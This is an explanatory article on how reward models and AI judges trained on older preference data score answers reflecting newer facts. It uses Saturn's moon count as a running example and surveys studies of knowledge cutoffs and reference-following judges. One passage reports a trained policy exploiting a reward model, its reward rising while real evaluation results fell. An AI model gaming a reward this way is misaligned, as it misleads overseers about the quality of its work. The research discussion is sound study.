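# How reward models trained on dated preference data judge newer answers

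## What is a reward model, and which dates does it carry?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers train a reward model on records of which answers people preferred, then train chatbots to produce answers that score well. Those records date from particular months and years, and so does the text used to train the language model it is built on. Facts, manners and moral opinions keep changing afterwards, so a reward model may give an answer a low score because the answer reflects something newer than the model's training data.

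Saturn's moons make a convenient case. The count stood at 82 in 2019 and reached 146 in 2023, as Andrews (2025) recounts in National Geographic. In March 2025 the International Astronomical Union recognised 128 more, which brought the total to 274 according to UBC News' *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons* (2025). Suppose that a company collected comparisons in autumn 2024, and that one of its annotators saw the question "How many known moons does Saturn have?" with the answers 82 and 146. The annotator chose 146, correctly. In June 2025 the company's chatbot, still in training, drafts two answers to the same question, one giving 146 and the other 274. The second is now right, and the reward model has to score both. (The counts are real; the company and its annotator are not.)

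### From comparisons to scores

The annotator's record is a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. To turn many such pairs into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of answer a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

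If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

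The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the weights to minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. For Saturn, that raises the score of 146 relative to 82. The answer 274 appears in no pair, so its score depends on what the model has generalised from other pairs and from the text its base model was trained on. The formula doesn't include dates, so training treats a comparison from 2021 the same as one from last week unless someone writes the date into the prompt or weights the pairs by age.

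An AI judge does a similar job in words. It is a language model that a developer prompts to grade an answer or pick the better of two, sometimes with a reference answer, and its verdict can serve as a label, a reward or a benchmark mark. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used one such judge, DeepSeek-V3-0324, to grade answers to questions about the news against reference answers. On a sample of 500 questions, it agreed well with two human annotators, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.81 and 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They still warn that the judge can give high marks to a plausible mistake. For example, if a model is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and answers that he is still alive as of 2025, the judge might give it a high mark even though the reference answer is 21 March 2025. Controlled studies have examined how AI judges treat facts newer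 than their own knowledge, but nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for reward models that output a single number.

### From scores to a trained model

Researchers call the language model in training the policy. Its usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π produces, and π_ref is a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and τ sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

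The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ), so it depends on how often the reference model produces an answer as well as on the reward. Suppose the reference model produces 146 nine times as often as 274, because most of its text predates March 2025. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the odds stay at nine to one after training. The two answers become equally likely only if the reward for 274 is higher by τ · ln 9, or about 2.2τ. If the reward for 146 is higher by that amount instead, the odds in its favor rise to 81 to one.

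Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does not use a separate reward model. Rearranging the expression for the best policy gives the reward of an answer as τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term drops out because Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards. The resulting loss depends only on the policy and the reference model, so developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The labels from autumn 2024 then affect the chatbot without first being used to train a reward model.

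### Four dates behind one score

At least four dates bear on whether the score for 274 comes out right.

- The knowledge cutoff of the base model is the date after which its training text holds little or nothing. Say that it is December 2022, when the count was 83.
- The compared answers have a date of their own, here spring 2024. An answer can be older than its date suggests, since a model writing in 2024 may still produce the 82 of 2019.
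- The label date is when the annotator judged the pair. In autumn 2024 the right number was 146.
- The query date is the date for which the answer has to be right. In June 2025 that meant 274.

These dates can differ in several ways. If the company had written its answers in January 2023 and offered 82 and 83, an annotator in autumn 2024 would have had no current answer to choose. The label would still have gone to 83, because a comparison records only which of two answers is better. If the answers are 146 and 274, an annotator should pick 146 in February 2025 but 274 in April, even though the answers haven't changed. The query date also keeps advancing. Astronomers announced 19 more moons between March and June 2026, bringing the total to 293, so both of the chatbot's drafts are wrong for a question asked today, though 274 is closer.

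A recent label date doesn't guarantee that the label reflects recent facts either, especially when an AI judge does the labelling. *Re-Search* (2026), a paper on how language models come up with research ideas, lists the cutoffs that providers state for several recent models, including August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If that date is right, GPT-5.4 could label a pair this month with nothing in its weights about the moons of 2026. Researchers call what a model holds in its weights parametric knowledge, as opposed to information given in the prompt.

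### Facts, conventions and moral judgments

The number of moons is a fact that can be checked against the record for a given date, but records change. UBC News had to update its announcement within a week, after astronomers linked 21 moons to lost ones first observed in 2004 and another team received official credit for the discovery. Statistical offices also revise inflation figures, so *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks answers against the figure as first published. Given a date and a rule like this, a grader can tell which of the two answers is right.

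Many dated facts appear inside advice, where people rarely think to ask for a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 µg of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on outdated, laxer American thresholds and gave no sign of doubt, although the European Union had set its limit at 15 µg in February 2024. An annotator without training in occupational health could easily have preferred that answer.

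Conventions of wording and conduct are harder to grade. They include the accepted name for a group of people, how formal a reply should be, and whether a medical answer should open with a disclaimer. Human ratings do change over time, though some of the change is noise. A survey can establish what most people preferred in 2022 and what they prefer now, but not that the older preference was a mistake in the way that 146 is a mistake today. A reward model that gives the newer usage lower scores does not match its users' preferences, and whether that is a fault depends on whose usage the developer wants it to follow.

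Even a unanimous survey would not settle whether a moral judgment is right. Suppose annotators in one year approve of an answer that says an employer may read its staff's private messages, and annotators five years later condemn it. Some people will see progress and others a change of fashion, and they can't resolve the disagreement by checking a record for a given date. A test with a right answer at each date is therefore possible only for facts.

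### What language-model research found from 2021

Concern about old training data predates the current generation of chatbots. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained language models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on articles from 2018 and 2019. They compared these with models of the same design trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test years. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts each next word, was higher for the models trained only on older text, by 6% on one collection of news, 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection. The gap widened month by month, fastest for proper nouns and numbers. The models also struggled with terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", around which public discussion had shifted. A smaller model trained on recent text could outperform one 60% larger trained without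 it.

One of their measurements shows how much parametric knowledge differs from text in the prompt. For words that had recently become common, perplexity was about 695 at the first appearance in an article and 76 at the second, provided the first was still in the model's context.

We can learn little about labels from perplexity, and a reward model adds labels to a language model. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) provide more relevant evidence in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*. They use "temporal misalignment" to mean the mismatch between the period a model's data comes from and the period when the model is used. They distinguish two sources of it, both of which can affect a reward model. Language changes, which makes the pretrained model stale, and the relation between a text and its correct label changes, which makes the labelled data stale.

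Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks, using equal amounts of labelled data from different periods and keeping the test period fixed. The loss in performance from training on data from another period varied widely by task. Over five years, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) fell by as much as 40 points for telling Republican from Democratic politicians by their tweets, but by only about one point for predicting the star ratings in Yelp restaurant reviews. Further training on unlabelled text from the test period helped only a little, much less than labelled data from that period.

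These results come from classifiers and small language models, not reward models, but they support two different guesses about reward models. The weak effect of unlabelled text suggests that training a newer base model on old comparisons will not make up for their age. However, the Yelp task is the closest of the eight to judging quality, and performance on it barely declined over time. Perhaps the general sense of what makes an answer good lasts for years, while the parts tied to names, numbers and politics become outdated quickly, which would fit both papers.

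### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers often publish a model's knowledge cutoff, one of the four dates, but the published date can mislead. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) gathered monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose versions a model predicted best. That month is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The RedPajama models had a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in their training data, but they best predicted versions from the middle of 2019.

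Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. New web crawls contain a lot of old text, including old copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences, so old versions pile up. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. The old count of 82 moons for Saturn would have had years to spread across the web this way, and a single page with the newer count does not outweigh those copies.

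That method needs access to the probabilities a model gives to each word, which many commercial services do not provide. LLMLagBench works from answers alone. Pęzik and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3-0324 draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles of 2021 to 2025. They then checked the candidates by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke, roughly seven for each week. The judge marks every answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm for detecting changepoints looks for the dates at which the average mark drops. They set the results beside the date that the provider states and the date that the model gives when asked:

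| Model | Provider's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

Even the provider's date is not always certain. *Re-Search* lists June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at the first drop and to 0.05 at the second, so its knowledge was patchy for almost two years before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that separate phases of training caused this. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, since developers may have trained a model to decline questions about events that its training text covered. The benchmark's judge, DeepSeek-V3-0324,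 has a cutoff too. Its knowledge ends in July 2024 by the benchmark's own measurement, so it can grade questions about 2025 only by using the reference answers.

Later work has tied the cutoff to the task. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models only a date and asked twenty times which way the outcome had gone. Jia set each model's cutoff at the last month for which it still recalled outcomes at more than a minimal rate. Some of these cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the vendor's date. Jia reports no cutoff for three small models because their answers were no better than guesses.

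Qian and colleagues used 2,226 multiple-choice questions on American economic and financial data, such as inflation, interest rates and share prices. GPT-5's accuracy held up until the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after the middle of 2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff and well before either drop in LLMLagBench. The most likely explanation is the choice of facts, since dozens of outlets repeat a big news story but fewer mention a given month's mortgage rate. Asking a model what it knows does not reliably show its cutoff either. GPT-5 answered 76% of the harder questions correctly, but when asked whether it knew the answer, it replied yes for only 38% of the full set.

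A reward model built on Llama-3.3-70B would thus start with parametric knowledge that ends in 2021 for some facts and in 2023 for others. The reward model can't answer a quiz that tests where this knowledge ends, because it no longer has the layer that produces words, but its base model can. The quiz should use the kind of question the reward model will have to score, since correct answers about interest rates would not show whether the model has the correct number of moons for a planet.

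## How can an old comparison count against a newer answer?

The annotator who chose 146 moons over 82 in autumn 2024 expressed no opinion about 274, because astronomers had not yet announced that count. If the reward model still scores 274 below 146 in June 2025, the old judgment has somehow carried over to an answer the annotator never saw.

The obvious carrier is the model's weights, since every answer's score depends on the same ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what one training step on one pair does to the score of an unseen answer. A reward model turns an answer a into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation h(a). The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A training step moves those weights toward the winner's representation and away from the loser's, so the score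 of any other answer changes by about

η · g · ⟨h(a), h(winner) − h(loser)⟩.

Here η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ordering of the pair. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two lists of numbers point in similar directions, negative when they point in opposite directions, and zero when they are unrelated. The derivation assumes that only the last layer changes, but Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments and the results still largely matched the formula.

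For Saturn, the gap between the new answer and the old one changes by η · g · ⟨h(274) − h(146), h(146) − h(82)⟩. The sign depends on how the model represents the three answers. If it represents them mainly by size, the step from 146 to 274 has the same direction as the step from 82 to 146, so the old label raises 274 relative to 146. The old label lowers 274 relative to 146 if the model mainly represents whether each answer agrees with its parametric knowledge, and that knowledge includes 146.

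An old comparison doesn't count against a newer answer by default, but it could in three plausible ways: annotators may have given conflicting labels on the same question, they may have rewarded wording that newer answers lack, or the base model may have been biased toward the older answer before it was trained on any labels.

### Conflicting labels on the same question

Suppose that a company collects 1,000 comparisons of the same two answers, 100 in each of ten periods. Annotators prefer the old answer in periods 1 to 8 and the new one in periods 9 and 10. Write m for r(new) − r(old). Training then minimises

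−200 · ln σ(m) − 800 · ln σ(−m),

and the minimum lies where σ(m) = 0.2, so m = ln(200/800) = −1.39. The reward model gives the new answer a 20% chance of being preferred, although every annotator in the last two periods preferred it.

Nothing has gone wrong with the fitting. For a comparison drawn at random from the whole archive, 20% is correct; it is wrong only for somebody asking in period 10. The annotators don't have to be unanimous either. If 90% of them prefer the favorite of the day in every period, the new answer wins 260 comparisons, and its fitted chance is 26%. In the unanimous case it draws level only at the end of period 16, because each old label needs a new one to offset it. (Giving older comparisons less weight would shorten the wait.)

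Developers may well mistake such a split for noise. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) point out in *Style-Debiased DPO* that several methods for making preference training robust treat imperfect pairs as mislabelled or low in quality. That could make a real change harder to learn. Suppose a method assumes that a random fifth of the labels are accidental reversals. The true probability p of preferring the old answer must then satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.8, which gives p = 1. The method therefore treats the 200 newest labels as errors, although they are the only ones that are right for today, and the estimated probability of preferring the new answer falls from 20% to zero.

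Of the three routes, this one has the strongest mathematical support, but it can operate only where annotators saw both answers before the change. That could easily have happened with conventions, since an annotator in any year might compare a medical answer that opens with a disclaimer to one that doesn't. It is much rarer with facts, since before March 2025 an answer that Saturn has 274 moons would have been a wild guess. If conflicting labels are the cause, enough new labels on the same questions should fix the problem, even if the base model and the style of answer stay the same.

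### Wording that earlier raters rewarded

A reward model learns whatever features distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, including features unrelated to the facts. Suppose annotators in 2022 preferred medical answers that opened with a disclaimer, and the company later dropped that convention. A 2026 answer that gives the current dosage guideline might score lower because it lacks a disclaimer, but it would look as if the reward model were penalizing the new guideline. The same could happen if raters once preferred refusals to a question that has since become ordinary.

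Whether a reward model applies such cues to new wording depends partly on the kind of model. Razin and colleagues compared explicit reward models, whose last layer outputs a score, with the implicit ones used in DPO, which compute a score from the probabilities the language model gives to each word. They trained both kinds to prefer four hand-written expressions of agreement to four expressions of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Both kinds ranked the original wording perfectly. On the paraphrases, explicit models kept their 100% accuracy, while implicit models fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing.

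This happens because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one. Training that makes one expression of agreement more likely can therefore take probability away from other words that would fit in the same place, even if they mean the same thing. So a DPO label in favor of 146 may do little to make 274 more likely, however similar the two sentences are otherwise. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for one-word answers and fixed representations, an implicit model's scores for two answers never move apart if neither answer appeared in training. The trained policy would then keep the reference model's odds between 274 and 293.

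With ordinary chat data, the contrast was less extreme. The researchers trained reward models from six language models on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 67% for the explicit models and from 65% to 60% for the implicit ones. On mathematics and code, which the training data didn't focus on, the implicit models did better, with 72% against 62%. An explicit scoring layer protects against rewording in some settings but not in all. None of these tests varied dates, and a newer answer, unlike a paraphrase, often differs in meaning as well as wording.

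#### Familiar words

A newer answer tends to contain words that were rare or absent in older text, such as the name of a new minister or drug. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) give some reason to think that reward models score rare words lower. They had ten open reward models score every item in their vocabularies (about 128,000 to 256,000 words and fragments each) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Common English words scored higher in eight of the ten models. They also scored higher in all ten when the prompt asked for the best thing, and in seven when it asked for the worst.

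Frequent words also tend to be pleasant, so a second analysis controlled for sentiment. The effect of word frequency remained significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best", and eight for "worst". It looks real but uneven, and it may not carry over from one-word answers about the greatest thing ever to sentences about Saturn. One counterexample in the same data is "sonder", a word coined in 2012, which one model ranked among its highest-scoring answers.

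Some words scored badly for another reason. Christian and colleagues print two models' rankings side by side, and both models gave words for minority groups some of their lowest scores. They suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of data meant to teach harmlessness, so the models learned to give the words themselves low scores. If that is right, a newly accepted name for a group could also score badly if it first enters the data through hostile prompts.

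The labels may already favor familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work that found this "typicality bias" in human preference data. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), AI judges similarly tended to prefer answers to which they assigned a higher probability, and controlling for this reduced their extra support for models of their own family by 61%. A judge will usually assign a lower probability to a fact from after its cutoff than to the fact it replaced, though neither paper tested dated facts.

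#### New facts lost to style

Yamamoto and Kawahara come closest to testing this route on facts that change. They used 8,819 cases in which a new fact replaced an old one, and first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on text that stated both facts and the period when each was true. The model then correctly answered 89% of questions about the new facts and 88% of those about the old ones. Next they applied standard DPO. In each pair, the preferred answer was a reference answer that was correct for the period in question, and the rejected answer was one the model had produced itself.

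In 85% of the pairs, the rejected answer was also factually correct and differed only in style, but DPO still made it less likely. Accuracy on the new facts fell to 62%, while accuracy on the old facts barely changed, at 86%, even though no reference answer had favored an outdated fact over a current one. Accuracy on the new facts may have fallen more because the model had learned them less firmly. Before any of this training, it could answer 15% of the questions about old facts but under 3% of those about new ones.

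They then changed only the loss. For the pairs that differed in style alone, they reversed the preference and gave each pair a weight of about 0.17, so that the 85% favoring one style balanced the 15% favoring the other. Accuracy rose to 99% on new facts and 98% on old ones, which is good evidence that style caused the damage. The result comes from a single training run with an AI model as grader, although they saw the same contrast in overall accuracy with two other base models. It also concerns a policy trained directly on the pairs, and nobody knows whether a reward model with a scoring layer would lose new facts in this way.

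If old comparisons count against newer answers because of wording, more varied pairs should help even when none of them mentions a newer fact. These could be short and long answers that are equally right, or correct answers with and without the disclaimer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would fully solve the problem. It describes a reward model retrained on data aimed at the biases of an earlier one. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons. But when a policy was trained against it, the policy's reward kept rising while its results on a separate evaluation, MindEval, rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. Varied data can remove the cues that people have thought of, but it leaves the others in place.

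### What the base model already prefers

A base model can favor an older fact even when it has learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata, a public database. The offices were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Automatic checks confirmed that each successor directly followed the predecessor and that the predecessor had served long enough to appear noticeably in the training text.

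The experiments used four open-weight models with no chat training. Each question had two forms, a plain one ("Who is the head of state of …?") and one that began "As of" a date in the successor's term. The main results compared the average log-probability per token that the model gave to each of the two names. When the models wrote freely, they often produced a definition or other text that named nobody, and none of the interventions reliably produced the newer name. Scoring supplied names suits the present question because a reward model also scores answers supplied to it.

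A model will prefer the predecessor if its training data never mentioned the successor. To exclude such cases, Hossain and colleagues kept a record for a given model only if the model gave the successor's name an average log-probability of at least −3, or roughly 5% per token, after the dated question. They then counted the records where the model preferred the old name after the plain question and the new name after the dated one.

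| Model | Share of kept records in conflict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% | 3.3–4.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% | 6.3–8.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 8.5% | 7.8–9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% | 9.6–11.1% |

In these cases, adding a short date prefix to the plain question made the newer name rank first 61% to 81% of the time. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact worked only 15% to 42% of the time. Copying the model's internal state at a single upper layer from the dated question into the plain one reversed the preference in 72% to 85% of cases. A reward model's scoring layer takes the state at the end of those upper layers as input, so it could plausibly pick up the same preference.

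Hossain and colleagues advise against reading the table as showing that bigger models have more of these conflicts, because the models also differ in family, training text, tokenizer and cutoff, and the intervals for Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral overlap. The two Qwen models are the only pair that differ just in size, and the filter kept different records even for those two. It kept 28% of all records for the smallest model and 66% for Llama.

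The title also slightly overstates the results. Each of the four models preferred the older name after the plain question in 53% to 54% of all records. For Llama, that is more than 4,600 records, of which 596, or about one in eight, count as conflicts. In the rest, Llama either failed the test of whether it knew the successor or did not switch when given the date. The rates describe office-holders in a benchmark, and Hossain and colleagues say these rates don't estimate how often users would encounter the problem.

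If the base model is the source of the problem, the study suggests that a newer one would fix it for some facts and introduce it for others. In the three larger models, conflicts peaked for changes from 2020 and 2021, and only Llama, which has a later cutoff, still had a substantial rate for changes from 2022 to 2024. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that old copies pile up in new web crawls. A newer model's training data includes plenty about a successor who took office in 2021, but if someone took office shortly before the model's cutoff, most of the data about that office still names the predecessor.

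#### Whether preference training washes it out

A base model's leaning matters here only if it survives training on preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that some leanings do. The paper starts with a difference between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When they scored answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma rated variants of "love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama rated variants of "freedom" highest.

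Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The same difference appeared in the underlying models' word probabilities before any preference training. To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing.

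The difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma faded after training on about 100,000 pairs from a larger dataset, but models built on Qwen still differed from both. A gap also remained in two reward models from another group, which had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those two used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

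This is the strongest evidence for any of the three routes in actual reward models, but it concerns values, not facts or dates. Llama and Gemma also come from different companies and differ in far more than the age of their text. Still, the evidence shows that a base model's preferences can partly survive training on tens of thousands of new labels. Labels probably don't always remove a preference for older facts either, but nobody has checked.

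### Why most old comparisons do no harm

Most preferences in an old dataset depend on something that hasn't changed, such as whether a program runs or an explanation is clear. The formula for a single training step shows why these pairs don't affect how newer answers compare with older ones. Suppose a representation has just two numbers, one for how clear an answer is and one for whether it gives the newer moon count. A pair in which a clear answer about knots beats a muddled one has the difference (1, 0). The answers 274 and 146, written equally clearly, differ by (0, 1). The inner product of these differences is zero, so training on the first pair may raise the scores of both moon answers but cannot change the gap between them, which determines the model's preference.

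Real representations are less tidy. If the clearer answers in an old dataset also tended to use older terms, the difference might be (1, −0.05), and each such pair would move the gap slightly against the newer answer. Thousands of them could add up, which is the wording route again. The effect weakens as the model learns, because the factor g shrinks. Once the model gives the right ordering a 95% chance, a pair moves the scores only a tenth as much as it did when the model was undecided. The restaurant ratings that Luu and colleagues studied barely aged, which also suggests that the effect can be limited.

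Pairs about accuracy can count against a newer answer even when their labels are still correct. Suppose an annotator in 2024 preferred "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. That label has nothing to do with Saturn. But a reward model can learn from many such pairs to favor answers that agree with its parametric knowledge, and if that knowledge includes 146 moons for Saturn, the Canberra label helps lower the score for 274. This is an inference from the formula, and no experiment appears to have tested it. If it is right, removing outdated labels would not help, because the labels causing the problem are correct. New labels about Saturn might correct the score for Saturn but not for a prime minister who took office last month. A newer base model would change both, so an experiment that varies the labels, the wording and the base model separately could show how each affects the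 scores of newer answers.

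## Do judges reject answers that are newer than their knowledge?

AI judges are easier to test for this than reward models, because they give their verdicts in words and researchers control the text they are given first. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists "knowledge recency" among the inherent weaknesses of such judges. In its example, a judge compares two answers to a question about COVID-19, one following the World Health Organization's latest guidelines and the other following guidelines from 2020. A judge that has not learned of the revision might prefer the outdated answer and call it more accurate.

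Li and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, introduced with the words "Consider a case", and they report no test of how often a judge makes the mistake. The judge in their example also has no reference answer. Developers often supply one, and the judge then only has to check whether the answer matches it. Even a judge that would otherwise put the number of Saturn's moons at 146 should be able to match an answer of 274 to a reference of 274.

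### References that contradict the judge

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges can do this, using 13 models as judges (three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen). The questions came from four public sets, with 1,000 each from NQ-Open, PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA. Each FreshQA question is labeled by whether its answer never changes, changes slowly or changes fast.

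For each question, Lee and colleagues kept the original reference and made a false one to swap in. For "Who played the Elephant Man in the film?", the original reference is John Hurt, and one of the swapped references is Dwayne Johnson. GPT-4o then wrote a full answer to match each reference. The judge is instructed to grade against the reference it is given, so it should accept only the Hurt answer when given the original reference and only the Johnson answer when given the swapped one.

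A judge's accuracy is the share of these verdicts it gets right, and the gap is its accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the swapped ones. Write a for the share of answers matching the swapped reference that the judge accepts, and b for the share of original answers that it still accepts. Then

accuracy with swapped references = (a + 1 − b) / 2.

A judge that knew all the true answers and ignored the references would score 0%. One that rejected everything would score 50%.

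The swaps came in several kinds. In a random swap, the false reference was the answer to another question in the same set, restricted to the same type of thing, so that a person replaced a person and a number replaced a number. The results for random swaps on FreshQA include some very large gaps:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the matching answer (a) | Accepted the original answer (b) |
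|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% | 34.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 73.4% | 53.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% | 16.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 98.9% | 75.7% | 53.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 97.3% | 86.8% | 96.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 8.2% |

In effect, GPT-4o usually required an answer to match both the reference and its own knowledge, and few answers could. It rejected 94% of the original answers because they did not match the reference, though it would have accepted most of them if it had relied only on its own knowledge. It also rejected about two thirds of the answers that did match the reference.

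That matters if a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, with 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The average advantage of the matching answer is a − b, or twice the accuracy minus one. On FreshQA, it is 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for GPT-5, so GPT-4o would still push a policy toward the reference, but only about a third as strongly as GPT-5. When accuracy falls below 50%, the advantage turns negative and the policy learns to contradict the reference. With random swaps on SciQ, six of the 13 judges scored below 50%, the lowest being Qwen-2.5-72B at 35.1%. None scored below 50% on the other three sets.

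GPT-5 lost between 0.4 and 2.8 points with random swaps, depending on the question set, so Lee and colleagues' claim that all the judges had substantial drops is too strong. They are right that size alone doesn't help. On NQ-Open, Qwen-2.5-32B had a gap of 30 points, compared with 24 for the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Training a model to reason at length before it answers may help more. On FreshQA, Qwen-3-30B lost 28.4 points, while the version trained this way lost 3.8.

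The reasoning models also made a different mistake. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted nearly every answer that matched the swapped reference, but it also accepted 23% of the original answers, which contradicted that reference. Pęzik and colleagues warned of this error in the George Foreman example. A judge like this does not penalize newer answers, but it can still give a policy little training signal to stop producing older ones.

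### Which references judges resist

Random swaps can produce absurd references. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the answer to a question about a goalkeeper changes from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who was never a footballer. For a second test, they had GPT-5 write plausible false answers and kept only those that none of the 13 judges accepted as true. The gaps were much smaller. On FreshQA, GPT-4o lost 8.4 points, GPT-4.1 lost 4.4, and the other 11 judges each lost at most 2.

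Most newer facts probably resemble the plausible swaps more than the random ones. A new head coach normally comes from within the sport, and a revised safety threshold is normally close to the old one. If so, the 33-point drop for GPT-4o greatly overstates the trouble an ordinary update would cause. But some real updates are surprising, and a judge whose training data gave Saturn 146 moons might well treat a count of 274 as implausible.

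Every judge also had a larger gap when the false answer was a famous person. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing the names of people in NQ-Open and PopQA with names of the 50 most viewed or 50 least viewed people on Wikipedia, taken from PopQA's list. A judge's training data presumably contains strong evidence that Dwayne Johnson did not play the Elephant Man, but much less evidence against someone it rarely mentions. If so, judges might be less likely to reject a newly appointed minister who is absent from their training data than a well-known politician who has moved to an unexpected job.

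FreshQA's labels further complicate the survey's claim, because the gaps were smaller on fast-changing questions than on questions whose answers never change. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges are less confident about facts that change often and so follow the reference more readily. That would be encouraging, since these facts are the most likely to have changed since a judge's cutoff. But the labels describe how often a fact changes, not whether it changed after a particular judge's training ended.

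If the explanation is right, judges are most likely to reject correct new answers about facts that stayed the same for a long time before changing. Elizabeth II died in September 2022 after 70 years as British monarch. A judge trained just before then would have read decades of text naming her as monarch, but would have seen mortgage rates change every week. Nobody appears to have tested judges separately on changes to long-stable facts.

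### False references and newer ones

The swapped references were all false, not newer facts, and the judges often had good reason to think they were false. The experiment therefore shows that a judge's knowledge can override a reference, but not how often that happens when the reference is right and the judge is out of date.

Another test is more relevant here. Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly, picked out those where its answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared. Since the judges could follow a swapped reference when they agreed with it, Lee and colleagues conclude that the failures come from conflicting knowledge and not from trouble with the instructions.

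That conclusion is reasonable, but the result is also some evidence against it. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge. If every contradiction spoiled the grading, the judges should have done worse with the original references than with their own answers, but they did about equally well with both. Perhaps a judge readily accepts a contradicting reference when its own answer was only a guess. Some of the contradictions were also slight. When asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", and the reference was "separationism".

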